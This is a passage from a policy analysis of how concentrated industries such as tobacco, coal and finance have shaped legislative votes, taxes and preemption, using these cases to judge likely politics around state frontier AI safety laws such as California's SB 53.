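Constituents' interest in the foreclosure act was measured by the share of mortgage debt in the district that was at least 30 days overdue. All but three Democrats voted yes, so the analysis covers Republicans, of whom 45 voted yes and 149 voted no. Mortgage defaults had risen sharply between 2005 and 2007, and among Republicans the default rate was unrelated to the member's ideology. A Republican whose district had a default rate one standard deviation higher was 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Votes were related to the recent rise in defaults but not to the 2005 level. Defaults on credit cards and car loans,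 which the act did not address, had no effect. The effect of mortgage defaults was roughly twice as large in close races.

The foreclosure study also estimates how many affected voters it takes to influence a member's vote. Republicans responded more strongly once about 3.5 percent of the people with credit records in a district were in default, or roughly 13,700 people. That is a third of the number who would have to switch sides to change the result of an average House race. In the earlier invented example, 8,000 developer employees live in eight districts, or 1,000 per district. Those employees might care more about a safety law than homeowners did about the foreclosure act, but they would still be a very small group of voters.

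Donations may also influence votes. Members who had received more money from the finance, insurance and real estate industry were more likely to support the bank rescue, by about 6 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of donations. Members with more finance workers in their districts were also more likely to support it, but the association with donations remained after controlling for those workers. Donors may, however, give to politicians who already agree with them. In a companion paper, *The Political Economy of the Subprime Mortgage Credit Expansion*, Mian and colleagues found that from 2002 the mortgage industry increasingly gave to representatives whose districts had many subprime borrowers.

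One study of the bank rescue vote tested whether money itself changed votes by looking at 24 members who were not running for reelection. Past donations made no difference to how they voted, as one would expect if money works by helping candidates win. This is suggestive, but the sample is small, and retiring members also no longer had to answer to voters who hated the rescue. The result also doesn't fit every donor, because a legislator may hope for a job in the industry after leaving office, and that hope should be strongest just before retirement.

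Party influences votes much more strongly in coal country. In *Carbon Geography*, Cragg, Zhou and colleagues (2013) studied the 2009 House vote on the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed 219 to 212, with only eight Republicans in favor. They used estimates of each district's carbon dioxide emissions per person, which count a power plant's emissions where the plant stands. Districts whose members voted yes averaged 3.9 tons of carbon per person, compared with 7.1 tons in districts whose members voted no.

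| Vote in the House | Difference between members or districts | Difference in the chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure relief, July 2008 (Republicans only) | Mortgage default rate one standard deviation higher | +12.6 points |
| Foreclosure relief, July 2008 (Republicans only) | Member one standard deviation more conservative | −16.3 points |
| Bank rescue, October 2008 | Donations from finance one standard deviation higher | +6 points |
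| Climate bill, June 2009 | District's emissions per person twice as high | −12 to −15 points |
| Climate bill, June 2009 | Member one standard deviation more conservative | −60 points |

The emissions effect is given as a range because the paper describes it as 15 points, but its coefficient implies about 12. The effect also could not be distinguished from zero once the analysis included the shares of emissions that came from industry and from power plants. A high industrial share made a no vote more likely, while a high power plant share had no clear effect. The paper suggests that electric utilities had less reason to fight because they expected to pass the cost on to customers, whereas manufacturers feared losing jobs. If that is right, an industry's opposition depends on whether it can raise prices as well as on where it is. AI developers that compete closely on price would have more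 reason to resist a costly rule, unless it binds all of them equally.

As a check, the study also tested whether emissions predicted votes on the 2010 health care act, which had nothing to do with carbon. The relationship was statistically insignificant, which its authors found reassuring. But the estimate was more than half as large as the one for the climate bill, so some of the apparent coal effect may be a general difference between rural and urban districts. Three earlier House votes on energy gave mixed results. Members from high-emission districts opposed a renewable electricity standard, but emissions did not clearly predict votes on mandatory emission limits or energy taxes in models that controlled for income and ideology. Senators from high-emission states opposed a 2008 climate bill and a renewable standard.

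The ideology score probably captures some of the industry's influence. If a coal district elects conservatives because they defend coal, its member's conservative record is partly a product of the local economy. Members may also copy their party leaders without thinking much about coal or ideology. This suggests local interests should matter most on issues where the parties have not taken clear positions. If AI safety becomes as partisan as climate policy, where developers are located will have less effect on how individual legislators vote.

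Studies of votes also miss bills that never reach a vote. The Senate did not vote on a climate bill in 2010. In an earlier version of the carbon paper, Cragg and colleagues noted that members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handled the 2009 bill, came from high-carbon districts. An industry concentrated in a few districts can therefore have more influence than floor votes suggest if those districts' representatives sit on the committee handling a bill.

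### Thirty-one years of tobacco taxes

State cigarette taxes are a closer parallel to frontier safety laws, because researchers can compare home states with other states over a long period. Golden, Ribisl and Perreira (2014), in *Economic and Political Influence on Tobacco Tax Rates*, collected the tax in every state and Washington, D.C., from 1981 to 2011, for a total of 1,581 observations. They matched each observation with the previous year's economic and political conditions, and classified 18 states as tobacco-growing because farmers there grew at least some tobacco during the period.

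By 2011 the average cigarette tax was $1.08 a pack in tobacco-growing states and $1.58 elsewhere. The paper reports that taxes were 41 percent higher in states that don't grow tobacco, with region, income, party control and other factors held constant. That figure is an approximation from a logarithmic model, and the precise difference is about 51 percent. The difference was larger after cigarette manufacturers settled lawsuits with the states in 1998.

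The definition of a tobacco state is broad, since a state with a few fields counts the same as Kentucky. *State-Level Affordability of Factory-Made Cigarettes among Current US Smokers* instead compares the major tobacco-growing states with all the others. In 2009 the average cigarette tax was 38.5 cents in the major growing states and $1.31 elsewhere. That comparison doesn't account for other differences between the states, such as incomes and attitudes in the South, so the true effect of growing tobacco presumably lies between the two estimates.

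The effect is surprisingly large, because a Kentucky cigarette tax applies to packs bought in Kentucky, and most Kentucky tobacco ended up in cigarettes smoked elsewhere. A higher tax there would have cost local farmers very little. Legislators may have wanted to show loyalty to growers, or feared that a tax increase at home would encourage other states to raise theirs. Another possible explanation is that tobacco states have more smokers, who also vote. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no consistent data on lobbying and did not include smoking rates in its model. If loyalty matters, a home state might protect AI developers even from rules that would cost them little.

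After 1999, taxes were also about 17 percent lower in states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers than in states with divided control. Before then, Republican control made no clear difference. When average taxes in bordering states were 10 percent higher, a state's own tax was about 2 percent higher, perhaps because shoppers had less reason to drive across the border. AI developers cannot avoid a state's safety law by crossing a border, so any imitation among states would have to come from sharing ideas or bill texts.

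### Whether regulated companies leave

The largest study of regulation and relocation concerns air pollution. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 and 1977, the federal government classified counties each year by whether they met its air quality standards, and polluting factories faced much stricter rules in counties that failed. The economist Michael Greenstone used this difference in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity* (2002). Using about 1.75 million observations of factories from the Census of Manufactures between 1967 and 1987, he compared the growth of polluting factories in strict and lenient counties, with factories that polluted little as a comparison group.

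Greenstone estimated that the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs over the first 15 years, relative to the lenient ones, or about 3 percent of American manufacturing employment. They also lost $37 billion in factories and equipment and $75 billion in output, in 1987 dollars.

The estimate compares employment in strict counties with employment in lenient ones, so a job that moves from a strict county to a lenient one counts twice. If the two groups were the same size and every lost job moved, 295,000 relocated jobs would produce the same estimate, and the country would have lost none. Greenstone could not tell how much of the loss was relocation. Either way, a governor whose state had strict counties had reason to fear losing jobs. But these rules depended on where a factory stood, so a company could avoid them by moving it, whereas moving an office does not avoid SB 53. Many of the companies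 that pulled out of New York after it began licensing cryptocurrency businesses gave up their customers in the state to do so.

A company that moves may also lose the benefits of being near its competitors. The main estimate of those benefits comes from Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, who followed 109,846 American inventors through their patents. The ten largest computer science clusters held 69 percent of the field's inventors. Moretti found that a city with a larger cluster in an inventor's field went with more patents per inventor, with an elasticity of 0.0676. In other words, patents rise in proportion to

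(cluster size)^0.0676

so a cluster 10 percent larger means about 0.65 percent more patents a year. If a developer moved from the Bay Area to a cluster a tenth as large, each inventor would produce about 14 percent fewer. Moretti also calculated that spreading inventors evenly across cities would reduce the number of American patents by 11 percent.

Moretti used Kodak's decline as a natural experiment. After 1996, digital cameras destroyed Kodak's business and shrank the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York, by almost half. Among inventors there with no connection to Kodak or photography, productivity fell by about 21 percent relative to inventors elsewhere. That decline implies an elasticity of about 0.34, five times the main estimate. Other local problems probably contributed, but there is no way to check this with only one city.

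In July, the American Economic Review (2026) published a comment in which the economist Michael Wiebe showed that two key tests of Moretti's main result contained errors. One test followed inventors who moved between cities, to see whether they patented more because of the move or had been more productive all along. Moretti's model did not isolate the change in cluster size that came from moving, and when Wiebe corrected this, the effect disappeared. The other test used the growth of companies' laboratories in other cities to rule out local causes such as subsidies. Because the data were not sorted by city, the code subtracted one city's figures from another's. With the code fixed, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

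Wiebe notes that errors in the data about who moved could hide a real effect, and he does not claim to have shown that clusters are useless. In the appendix to the comment, he also reverses a second finding, that inventors in large clusters produce better patents. Later patents cite theirs less often on average, perhaps because large companies file many weak patents to use in lawsuits. In a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe lists eight smaller problems. One works in the other direction, because Moretti had understated how much stronger the relationship between cluster size and patents is in the largest clusters, which resemble the Bay Area.

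The correction makes it harder to dismiss companies' threats to leave. Before the correction, one could argue that a developer leaving the Bay Area would give up a measurable share of its research output. That may still be true, but the evidence now shows only a correlation. The data also end in 2007, and patents are a poor measure of AI research, much of which companies publish or keep secret. A company's greater worry may be that its researchers would refuse to move and instead join a nearby rival, a loss that Moretti did not try to measure.

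Individual researchers respond to money. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017), Moretti and Daniel Wilson studied where the most prolific American inventors moved between 1976 and 2010. When inventors' after-tax income in one state rose by 1 percent relative to another, the flow of inventors toward the first state rose by about 1.8 percent in the long run. Few inventors move in any one year, so even a large percentage change in the flow has only a small effect on where most of them live. A tax also affects every high earner in a state, while SB 53 costs researchers nothing directly.

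### Why there is no regression for AI laws yet

No published statistical study appears to explain which states adopt frontier safety laws, or to measure whether developers have moved because of them. By December 2026 states had enacted only three such laws. A common rule of thumb is that predicting a yes-or-no outcome requires about ten cases of the rarer result for each explanatory factor, and adoption has at least four plausible factors: party control, the presence of developers, population and what other states have done.

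Three laws are too few to reveal much. Of the three home states, California, Texas and Washington, only California has enacted one. If the three laws had been assigned to states at random, at least one home state would have received one 17 percent of the time, so the actual pattern is no evidence that hosting developers makes a law more or less likely. The evidence for party control is slightly stronger. If 15 states share some trait and all three laws passed in those states, chance would produce that result only about 2 percent of the time. But states that share a party also share incomes, urban populations and attitudes toward business, and one can't separate these influences with three laws. States also borrow one another's bills, so the three laws are not independent decisions.

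Researchers could learn more by studying bills and votes, because legislators have introduced many more AI bills than they have passed, and each floor vote records dozens of individual choices. One could test whether members with more AI workers in their districts voted differently on SB 53, as Mian and colleagues did for members with more mortgage defaults in theirs. The test would mostly measure party, though, unless members of the same party split on the bill.

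Relocation is just as hard to study, because there are so few frontier developers and each has many reasons to move. xAI, once based in the Bay Area, merged with Texas-based SpaceX soon after SB 53 took effect, so a simple count of headquarters would include it as an exit. But Elon Musk had announced SpaceX's departure from California in July 2024 over an unrelated state law on schools and gender identity. Anthropic raised its $65 billion while subject to SB 53, so investors evidently did not regard the law as a serious burden, though its duties are light and a stricter law might worry them more.

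### How the predictions fare

The prediction that states without AI developers will pass stricter safety laws has the best support, because states without tobacco farms taxed cigarettes much more heavily for three decades. But a cigarette tax raises money for the state, which a safety law doesn't, and it needs no cooperation from a manufacturer that might withdraw its product.

Only indirect evidence supports the prediction that home-state chambers will pass safety bills. Studies of trade and of the 2008 votes suggest that an industry with few voters in few districts should lose floor votes. Legislatures in tobacco states are the obvious counterexample because they kept taxes low, but farmers grew tobacco across many rural counties, so far more legislators represented tobacco growers than represent AI developers. Golden and colleagues also recorded only the final tax rate, so their data cannot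 show whether a legislature or a governor kept it low.

For the same reason, none of these studies directly tests whether executives act as brakes. There are only hints from the tobacco data and the foreclosure act. Tobacco taxes were neither higher nor lower after years with an election for governor. President Bush threatened to veto an earlier version of the foreclosure act in May 2008, then dropped the threat on the day the House voted in July. Between the House votes on the two versions, 19 Republicans switched from no to yes, but 14 switched the other way, and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were nearing collapse. A better test would take bills that passed both chambers in many states and check whether governors vetoed them more often where the affected industry was large.

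No study in this literature has tested the prediction about preemption either. Busch and Reinhardt's work on quotas implies that developers will struggle in Congress unless they win support from members whose districts have other industries or data centers. The bank rescue fits the prediction that a shock or compensation can get a stalled law passed. The House rejected it on September 29, 2008, the stock market fell sharply, and four days later the House passed it after 58 members switched from no to yes. But the second version also raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and added tax breaks, so it is impossible to tell from the votes whether fear or the additions changed members' minds.

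## Tobacco: local control, state lawsuits and a federal law after 45 years

The studies of cigarette taxes compare states but leave out the political fights behind the rates. Those fights ran from January 1964, when the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, to June 2009, when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate cigarettes. For most of those 45 years, an industry based in a few southeastern states held off strict federal safety rules, while cities, states without growers and state attorneys general found other ways to regulate it.

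Weak evidence does not explain the delay. According to American Heritage, the Surgeon General's committee analyzed data on more than 1.1 million men and found that smokers' death rate from heart disease was 70 percent higher than nonsmokers', and their death rate from lung cancer was almost 1,000 percent higher. Two years earlier, a scientist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds had called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" in an internal memo, which a plaintiffs' lawyer publicized in 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms*.

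### Farmers, quotas and senators

Federal policy helped keep tobacco growing in its traditional regions. From the 1930s the government guaranteed farmers a minimum price and limited how much they could sell. It assigned the right to sell, called a quota, to farms that had grown tobacco before, which confined the crop to those regions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* explains. Stigler said industries ask governments for this kind of barrier to new competitors. The Saturday Evening Post (1964) put federal support for tobacco at $40 million in 1963 and the crop's value at about $1,000 an acre. It described the senators who defended tobacco as one of the most effective blocs in Congress.

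Those senators could also trade votes on other matters. Mother Jones (1996) reports, based on one health official's memory, that a trustee of the American Medical Association told a closed meeting in 1960 that the association must stay silent on smoking. The trustee said senators from tobacco states had threatened to oppose the association over Medicare, the proposed health insurance program for the elderly that it was trying to stop. The association did decline to endorse the Surgeon General's report, and members of Congress cited its silence when they called for more research.

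### The 1965 labeling law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, acted first, announcing in June 1964 that cigarette packs and advertisements would have to carry a warning. It proposed a warning that smoking was dangerous and "May Cause Death from Cancer and Other Diseases", according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*.

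The cigarette companies' lobbyist was Earle Clements, a former Kentucky senator who had been close to President Johnson in the Senate. Clements saw that some warning was unavoidable and, according to EBSCO's *Federal Law Requires Cigarette Warning Labels*, advised the companies to ask Congress for one because they could lobby elected legislators more effectively than appointed commissioners.

U.S. Congress' *Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act* (1965) required every cigarette pack to say "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health statement on packs, with no end date, and from requiring any health statement in cigarette advertising until July 1969. One stated purpose of the law was to protect "commerce and the national economy" from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

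The Senate passed the bill by 72 to 5. The House had wanted to bar the FTC permanently from requiring warnings in advertisements, but settled for a four-year ban and approved the final version by 286 to 103, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Johnson signed it without comment, although some in his administration had wanted a veto. Tobacco states could not have produced those majorities alone. Many members voted for the bill because it required a warning where none existed, and the companies needed only to keep that warning mild and prevent anyone from adding to it.

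Two years later the FTC told Congress there was "virtually no evidence" that the label had any significant effect. The warning even helped the companies in court, where they could argue that smokers had known the risk.

In 1969, as the ban on advertising rules was about to expire, the FTC again proposed a warning in cigarette advertisements. Congress responded with a second law, which President Nixon signed in April 1970. It banned cigarette advertising on radio and television and strengthened the warning on packs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act and Preemption Revisited* (2009), it also barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising or promotion. This time the bar had no end date. The Senate approved the final text by 75 to 9, according to Voteview's *91st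 Congress > Senate > Vote 327* (1970).

These laws only partly match the prediction that an industry that loses in the states will seek preemption. In 1964 the threat came from a federal agency, so the companies went to Congress mainly to stop that agency, and the same bill also protected them from the states.

### Rules from places without growers

The preemption clauses covered packs and advertising. States could still tax cigarettes, punish sales to minors, decide where people could smoke and sue companies for fraud, and most regulation over the next 30 years took one of these forms.

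Minnesota required nonsmoking areas in most public places in 1975. In California, Berkeley restricted smoking in restaurants in 1977, and San Luis Obispo banned it in all indoor public places, including bars, in 1990. Neither Minnesota nor California had farmers with federal tobacco quotas. States without growers also raised their cigarette taxes much more than tobacco-growing states did.

Cigarette companies found city councils hard to influence. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the industry's Tobacco Institute, told the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1995 that the industry could never win at the local level, where councillors knew its opponents. Its priority was therefore to have smoking rules set by Congress or, failing that, by state legislatures. In 1993 North Carolina's legislature did as the industry wanted and barred local governments from adopting smoking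 rules stricter than the state's. The bar took effect three months later, and dozens of local boards hurried to pass rules first.

Local regulation worked without much help from Congress. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 40 percent in 1964 to about 20 percent by 2009, before the FDA had used its new powers. Taxes, smoking bans and public knowledge all contributed, and the timing makes it hard to attribute most of the decline to any one of them.

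### A governor against his attorney general

Juries had usually refused to make cigarette companies pay individual smokers, who had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, avoided this problem by suing on behalf of the state. Mississippi had paid for smokers' treatment through Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. According to Governing, Moore argued that the companies had been unjustly enriched when taxpayers covered the damage. He filed in a court where a judge decides without a jury. No government had sued the companies for such costs before.

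Mississippi's Republican governor, Kirk Fordice, tried to stop Moore, a Democrat. Fordice asked the trial court for an order, and about a year later, in February 1996, he went to the state's Supreme Court. According to Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi Governor Sues to Halt Lawsuit* (1996), he feared that the case would give Mississippi an anti-business reputation and expected similar suits against the makers of other legal products. In Deseret News' *Mississippi Chief Fighting Suit Against Tobacco Companies*, he said the lawsuit was about "big bucks, big money and big publicity".

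Fordice argued that the Medicaid division belonged to the governor's office, so only the governor could sue to recover its money. The Mississippi Supreme Court dismissed his petition in *In re Fordice* (1997) because it had no jurisdiction to act as a trial court, and it did not decide who was right. On the same day, it dismissed a petition in which the cigarette companies had made the same argument. The chief justice, who dissented in *In re Corr-Williams Tobacco Company* (1997), agreed that someone should have sued the companies but thought that Moore needed the governor's permission.

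Philip Morris lost more than $9 billion in market value that day, although the ruling only let the case go to trial. By then nearly two dozen similar suits were under way. The companies settled with Mississippi in July 1997 for about $3.4 billion, so the courts never resolved the dispute over authority.

Fordice clearly tried to act as a brake, though on a lawsuit rather than a bill. But Mississippi was not a home state of the tobacco industry, and none of the later federal payments to quota owners went there. He was worried about what other companies would think, much as Lindblom would have expected. A governor may therefore resist safety rules even where the regulated industry employs almost nobody. Fordice failed because Mississippi's voters elect their attorney general separately from the governor. If Moore, the attorney general, had worked for him, the case would probably have ended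 in 1996.

### The Senate bill and the settlement

In June 1997 the tobacco companies and a group of state attorneys general agreed on a national deal worth $368.5 billion. The companies would accept FDA regulation and limits on advertising in exchange for protection from some kinds of lawsuits. Only Congress could grant that protection, so the deal needed a federal law.

Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, sponsored the bill. It would have added $1.10 to the price of a pack of cigarettes and given the companies less protection from lawsuits than they had negotiated. The companies withdrew their support and ran advertisements calling the bill a huge tax increase. The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill* put the cost of the campaign at $50 million, while press reports in a Federal Election Commission file put it at $40 million.

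On June 17, 1998, a Senate vote to end debate on the McCain tobacco bill failed 57 to 42, three votes short of the 60 needed. CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* reported that 14 Republicans voted yes and only two Democrats voted no. California Healthline's news digest *TOBACCO* identified the two as Wendell Ford of Kentucky and Charles Robb of Virginia. Both came from major tobacco states, which suggests that local industry can pull legislators away from their party. Still, the six main growing states had only 12 senators, so at least 30 of the 42 no votes came from elsewhere. Most of those senators were Republicans who objected to a tax increase or wanted to avoid a fight with their supporters before an election.

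Tobacco states also had influence through senior members of the majority party. Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who ran the Republicans' Senate campaigns, told the majority leader that defending tobacco would help more than it hurt in close races in North Carolina and Kentucky. According to Time, McConnell added that the industry had promised advertisements defending Republicans accused of killing the bill. That November the Republicans lost in North Carolina and won narrowly in Kentucky.

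The attorneys general then made a deal that did not need Congress. In November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Four states, including Mississippi, had already settled separately. The companies also agreed to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising. They covered much of the cost by raising prices, starting with an immediate increase of about 45 cents a pack.

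The settlement bypassed the tobacco bloc in the Senate because it didn't require a Senate vote. It also gave states less incentive to regulate further, since their annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales.

### Paying the growers

American growers were losing markets by then, because federal price guarantees made their tobacco more expensive than foreign leaf. The quotas for the two main types fell by more than half after 1997. Many farmers rented their quotas from landowners who no longer grew tobacco, and the rents rose as quotas became scarcer. In 2004 Congress abolished the quotas and price guarantees and compensated the people who had depended on them.

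Quota owners received $7 for each pound of quota, and active growers received $3 for each pound they had the right to sell, both in ten annual installments. An average North Carolina grower, who sold about 45,000 pounds a year and owned the quota for a third of it, would have received about $239,000 in total. The payments cost about $9.6 billion, under a cap of $10.14 billion that also covered the disposal of leftover stocks. Manufacturers and importers paid the cost, at around 5 cents a pack.

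| State | Estimated payments | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina | $3.94 billion | 41% |
| Kentucky | $2.47 billion | 26% |
| Tennessee | $0.77 billion | 8% |
| South Carolina | $0.72 billion | 8% |
| Virginia | $0.67 billion | 7% |
| Georgia | $0.61 billion | 6% |
| Seven other states | $0.44 billion | 5% |

Health groups had hoped to trade this money for FDA regulation. The Senate's version contained both, and the Congressional Research Service noted that many of those involved saw the link as politically necessary. The House's version and the final law left out FDA regulation. Growers got compensation without giving up anything on safety, and health groups lost their main leverage.

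### The 2009 act

In 1996, under President Clinton, the FDA had tried to regulate cigarettes without a new law, on the ground that nicotine is a drug. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in 2000 that the agency lacked this authority, partly because Congress had passed its own tobacco laws since 1965 without giving the FDA that role. The labeling law that Clements had arranged in 1965 therefore helped block stricter regulation by the FDA.

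In 2008 the House passed a bill to give the FDA power to regulate tobacco by 326 to 102, enough to override a veto. The Bush administration threatened one, according to Slow Boring's *The forgotten politics of "big tobacco"*, and the Senate never voted on the bill. In 2009 the new president supported it, and Democrats had a much larger majority in the Senate.

The companies were also divided. Philip Morris, the largest, had supported FDA regulation since the early 2000s, when no other major manufacturer did. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest, opposed the bill. PBS's *Senate Votes to Give Regulators New Powers Over Tobacco* reports their argument that restrictions on new products would lock in Philip Morris's market share. These competitors, who expected to lose from regulation, were voicing Stigler's suspicion about it. Philip Morris may also have wanted a better reputation and fewer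 lawsuits. Its support does not show that the law was weak.

The division was geographic. Reynolds and Lorillard had their headquarters in North Carolina, which had 12,000 tobacco farms and 65,000 tobacco jobs, according to The Washington Times (2009). The state's senators, the Republican Richard Burr and the Democrat Kay Hagan, led the opposition. They proposed a separate tobacco agency instead of the FDA and lost 60 to 36, according to Convenience Store News' *Senate Passes Bill for FDA to Regulate Tobacco*. The Senate passed the bill 79 to 17 on June 11, and the House agreed the next day, 307 to 97, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Congress Approves Tobacco Regulation Bill* (2009).

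Hagan was the only Democrat to vote against the 2009 act, CSP Daily News reported. Neither of Virginia's senators, both Democrats, opposed it, although Robb had voted against the 1998 bill when he was a Virginia senator. Philip Morris, the state's largest cigarette company, had its headquarters there and now wanted the law. The two votes are not quite comparable because the 2009 act, unlike the 1998 bill, included no large price increase.

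The act allows the FDA to regulate how companies make, market and sell cigarettes, but not to ban them. It also returned some power to states and cities, which can now limit the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising but not its content, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §1334*.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Of the five predictions, tobacco best fits the one that places without the industry will regulate it more strictly. Smoking rules largely followed the same pattern as taxes, and Mississippi was the first state to sue. The prediction that home-state legislatures will pass safety bills fits badly, because North Carolina's legislature overruled the state's cities.

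Fordice and Bush tried to stop measures against the tobacco industry, while Clinton's FDA moved to regulate tobacco without waiting for Congress. Presidents may block such measures less reliably than governors because a tobacco state's losses are a small part of the national economy, though party explains the difference between Clinton and Bush at least as well.

The evidence that shocks, splits and compensation helped overcome opposition to tobacco regulation is mixed. The Surgeon General's report was a shock, and it led to a law that mostly suited the industry. A split among the companies came before the 2009 act, but so did a change of president and a larger Democratic majority. The buyout may have reduced growers' resistance by ending their stake in the quota system. But it came five years before the act, and North Carolina's senators still fought the bill.

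Tobacco differed from AI most in how many voters had a financial stake in it. By the time of the buyout, there were about 57,000 active growers, but 416,000 people owned quotas. The quota owners were spread over rural counties in several states, and many received rent from a crop they no longer grew. Frontier developers have no comparable base of voters, so they would have to rely more on money and on allies in other states who want data centers or fear falling behind China.

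The other difference favors AI developers. By 1964 researchers had counted the deaths from smoking, and by 1994 states could add up the medical bills, which Moore's lawsuit depended on. An attorney general cannot recover losses from an AI catastrophe that has not happened. The tobacco cases also forced companies to hand over their internal records, more than 28 million pages in Minnesota alone. Without such lawsuits, the public will depend more on disclosure rules and whistleblower protections, like those in SB 53, to learn what developers know about their models.

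## Coal: presidential vetoes, regional bargains and compensation

Coal had a broader political base than tobacco. In the 1970s companies mined it from Pennsylvania to Montana, and utilities in most states burned it. But eastern and western producers often wanted different things, mainly because eastern coal tends to contain more sulfur. Congress passed laws on strip mining and new power plants in 1977, and a law on acid rain in 1990. Each time, legislators from coal states had to choose between trying to block the law and bargaining over who would bear its costs.

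### Two vetoes and a new president

Strip mining removes the soil and rock above a coal seam instead of tunneling to it. Companies often left bare slopes that slid into valleys, and a House committee estimated that acid drainage had ruined 11,000 miles of streams. After six years of hearings and failed bills, Congress agreed in December 1974 on a bill that would require companies to restore the land they mined. Federal officials would set the standards, and states could enforce them.

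President Ford refused to sign the surface mining bill, S. 425. In his *Memorandum of Disapproval of Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Legislation* (1974), he cited an official estimate that the law would cut coal production in 1977 by 48 to 141 million tons. Congress had already adjourned, so it could not vote to override him. Ford's officials disagreed about the bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *Enrolled Bill S. 425* (1974) lists the Interior Department, which would have run the program, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies in favor of signing. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Federal Energy Administration and Ford's White House advisers favored a veto.

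Congress tried again in 1975 with a bill it had weakened to meet most of the administration's objections, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Strip Mining III* (1975). The Senate passed it by voice vote, and Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 133* (1975) records that the House passed it by 293 to 115. Ford (1975), in *Veto of a Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Bill*, warned that up to 36,000 people would lose their jobs and that the country would lose 40 to 162 million tons of coal, or 6 to 24 percent of expected production. Utilities would then have to burn more foreign oil, less than two years after the Arab oil embargo. Yet by his own figures, the milder bill he had proposed in February would have cut production by 33 to 80 million tons, so the two estimates overlapped between 40 and 80 million tons.

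On June 10, 1975, the House failed to override the veto by a vote of 278 to 143, as Voteview's *94th Congress > House > Vote 200* (1975) shows. The 278 votes were three short of the number needed and 15 fewer than the bill had received in May. The bill included cash benefits for people who lost their jobs because of it, but the president still vetoed it.

GAO's *Evaluation of the Analysis Supporting President Ford's Veto of H.R. 25* (1977), an audit done for Congress two years after the veto, called the estimated production losses speculative. It found that officials had left much of the analysis undocumented, used a wrong factor to convert coal into oil, and ignored the jobs the law would create. The United Mine Workers had supported the bill because they expected work restoring land. House members had no such audit in 1975 and had to rely on the administration's numbers when they voted.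 A governor who hears that a safety law will drive companies away is in a similar position, since nobody can check the forecast before the deadline for signing.

Jimmy Carter supported a strip mining law in his 1976 campaign and won. The House bill introduced in 1977 was nearly identical to the one Ford had vetoed, according to an explanation Senator Lee Metcalf of Montana placed in the Congressional Record (1977). The Senate approved the final version 85 to 8 (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 310*, 1977), and the House approved it 325 to 68 (Surf Wiki, a copy of Wikipedia). In *Remarks on Into Law the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act*, Carter (1977) said he would have preferred a stricter bill and that Congress had "watered down" parts of it. Mines producing less than 100,000 tons a year got 18 months instead of nine before most of the interim standards applied to them.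 Companies had to pay 35 cents for each ton of strip-mined coal to repair old damage, and half the money had to go back to the state or reservation where it was collected.

This is the clearest case so far of a president blocking legislation, because the president changed while the bill and the party balance in the House barely did. Democrats held 291 House seats after the 1974 election and 292 after the 1976 one. The number of House members voting no also fell by more than half between the override vote and 1977, which suggests that many of the 143 who voted to sustain the veto had been backing Ford rather than coal companies.

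### Why the act set a national minimum

Congress justified national standards with a finding that competition between coal companies in different states could otherwise make it harder for any state to keep its mining rules strict enough.

If Kentucky made companies restore mined land at a cost of $2 a ton and Tennessee did not, a utility in Ohio could save money by buying from Tennessee. Kentucky would then lose mining jobs even though no mine had moved. Its legislators may therefore settle for weaker rules than they would choose if every state had the same ones. The 1977 act set a federal minimum that states could exceed but not weaken. A state could run its own program with the Interior Department's approval. Otherwise, the department would run one there.

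An association of Virginia coal producers and 63 of its member companies sued, and the state joined them. A federal judge struck down central parts of the act, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed those rulings in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). The Court compared the law to the federal minimum wage, which also keeps states from competing by lowering standards. Kentucky, Illinois, Texas and Wyoming were among the states that had asked the Court to side with the judge. So several of the states that the act was meant to protect from one another did not want that protection, at least not with federal supervision.

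It is less clear how far competition between states had held standards down. Ford pointed out in 1975 that 21 states, which together produced over 90 percent of strip-mined coal, had passed or strengthened mining laws since 1971, whereas a race to the bottom should have weakened them. But Congress was debating a federal law during those years, so states had reason to act first in the hope of making one unnecessary. Many of their laws also fell short of the federal minimum. Of the 24 state programs submitted by March 1980, the Interior Department approved three outright, eight on condition of changes and ten only in part. It rejected the other three because the state legislatures had not passed the necessary laws.

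### West Virginia's own rules

West Virginia passed the country's first strip mining law in 1939. In 1971 its legislature considered banning strip mining, but settled for a two-year moratorium in 22 counties with little or no strip mining, out of the state's 55. The governor could not have blocked a stricter law, because a simple majority of legislators can override a veto there, but too few legislators really wanted one.

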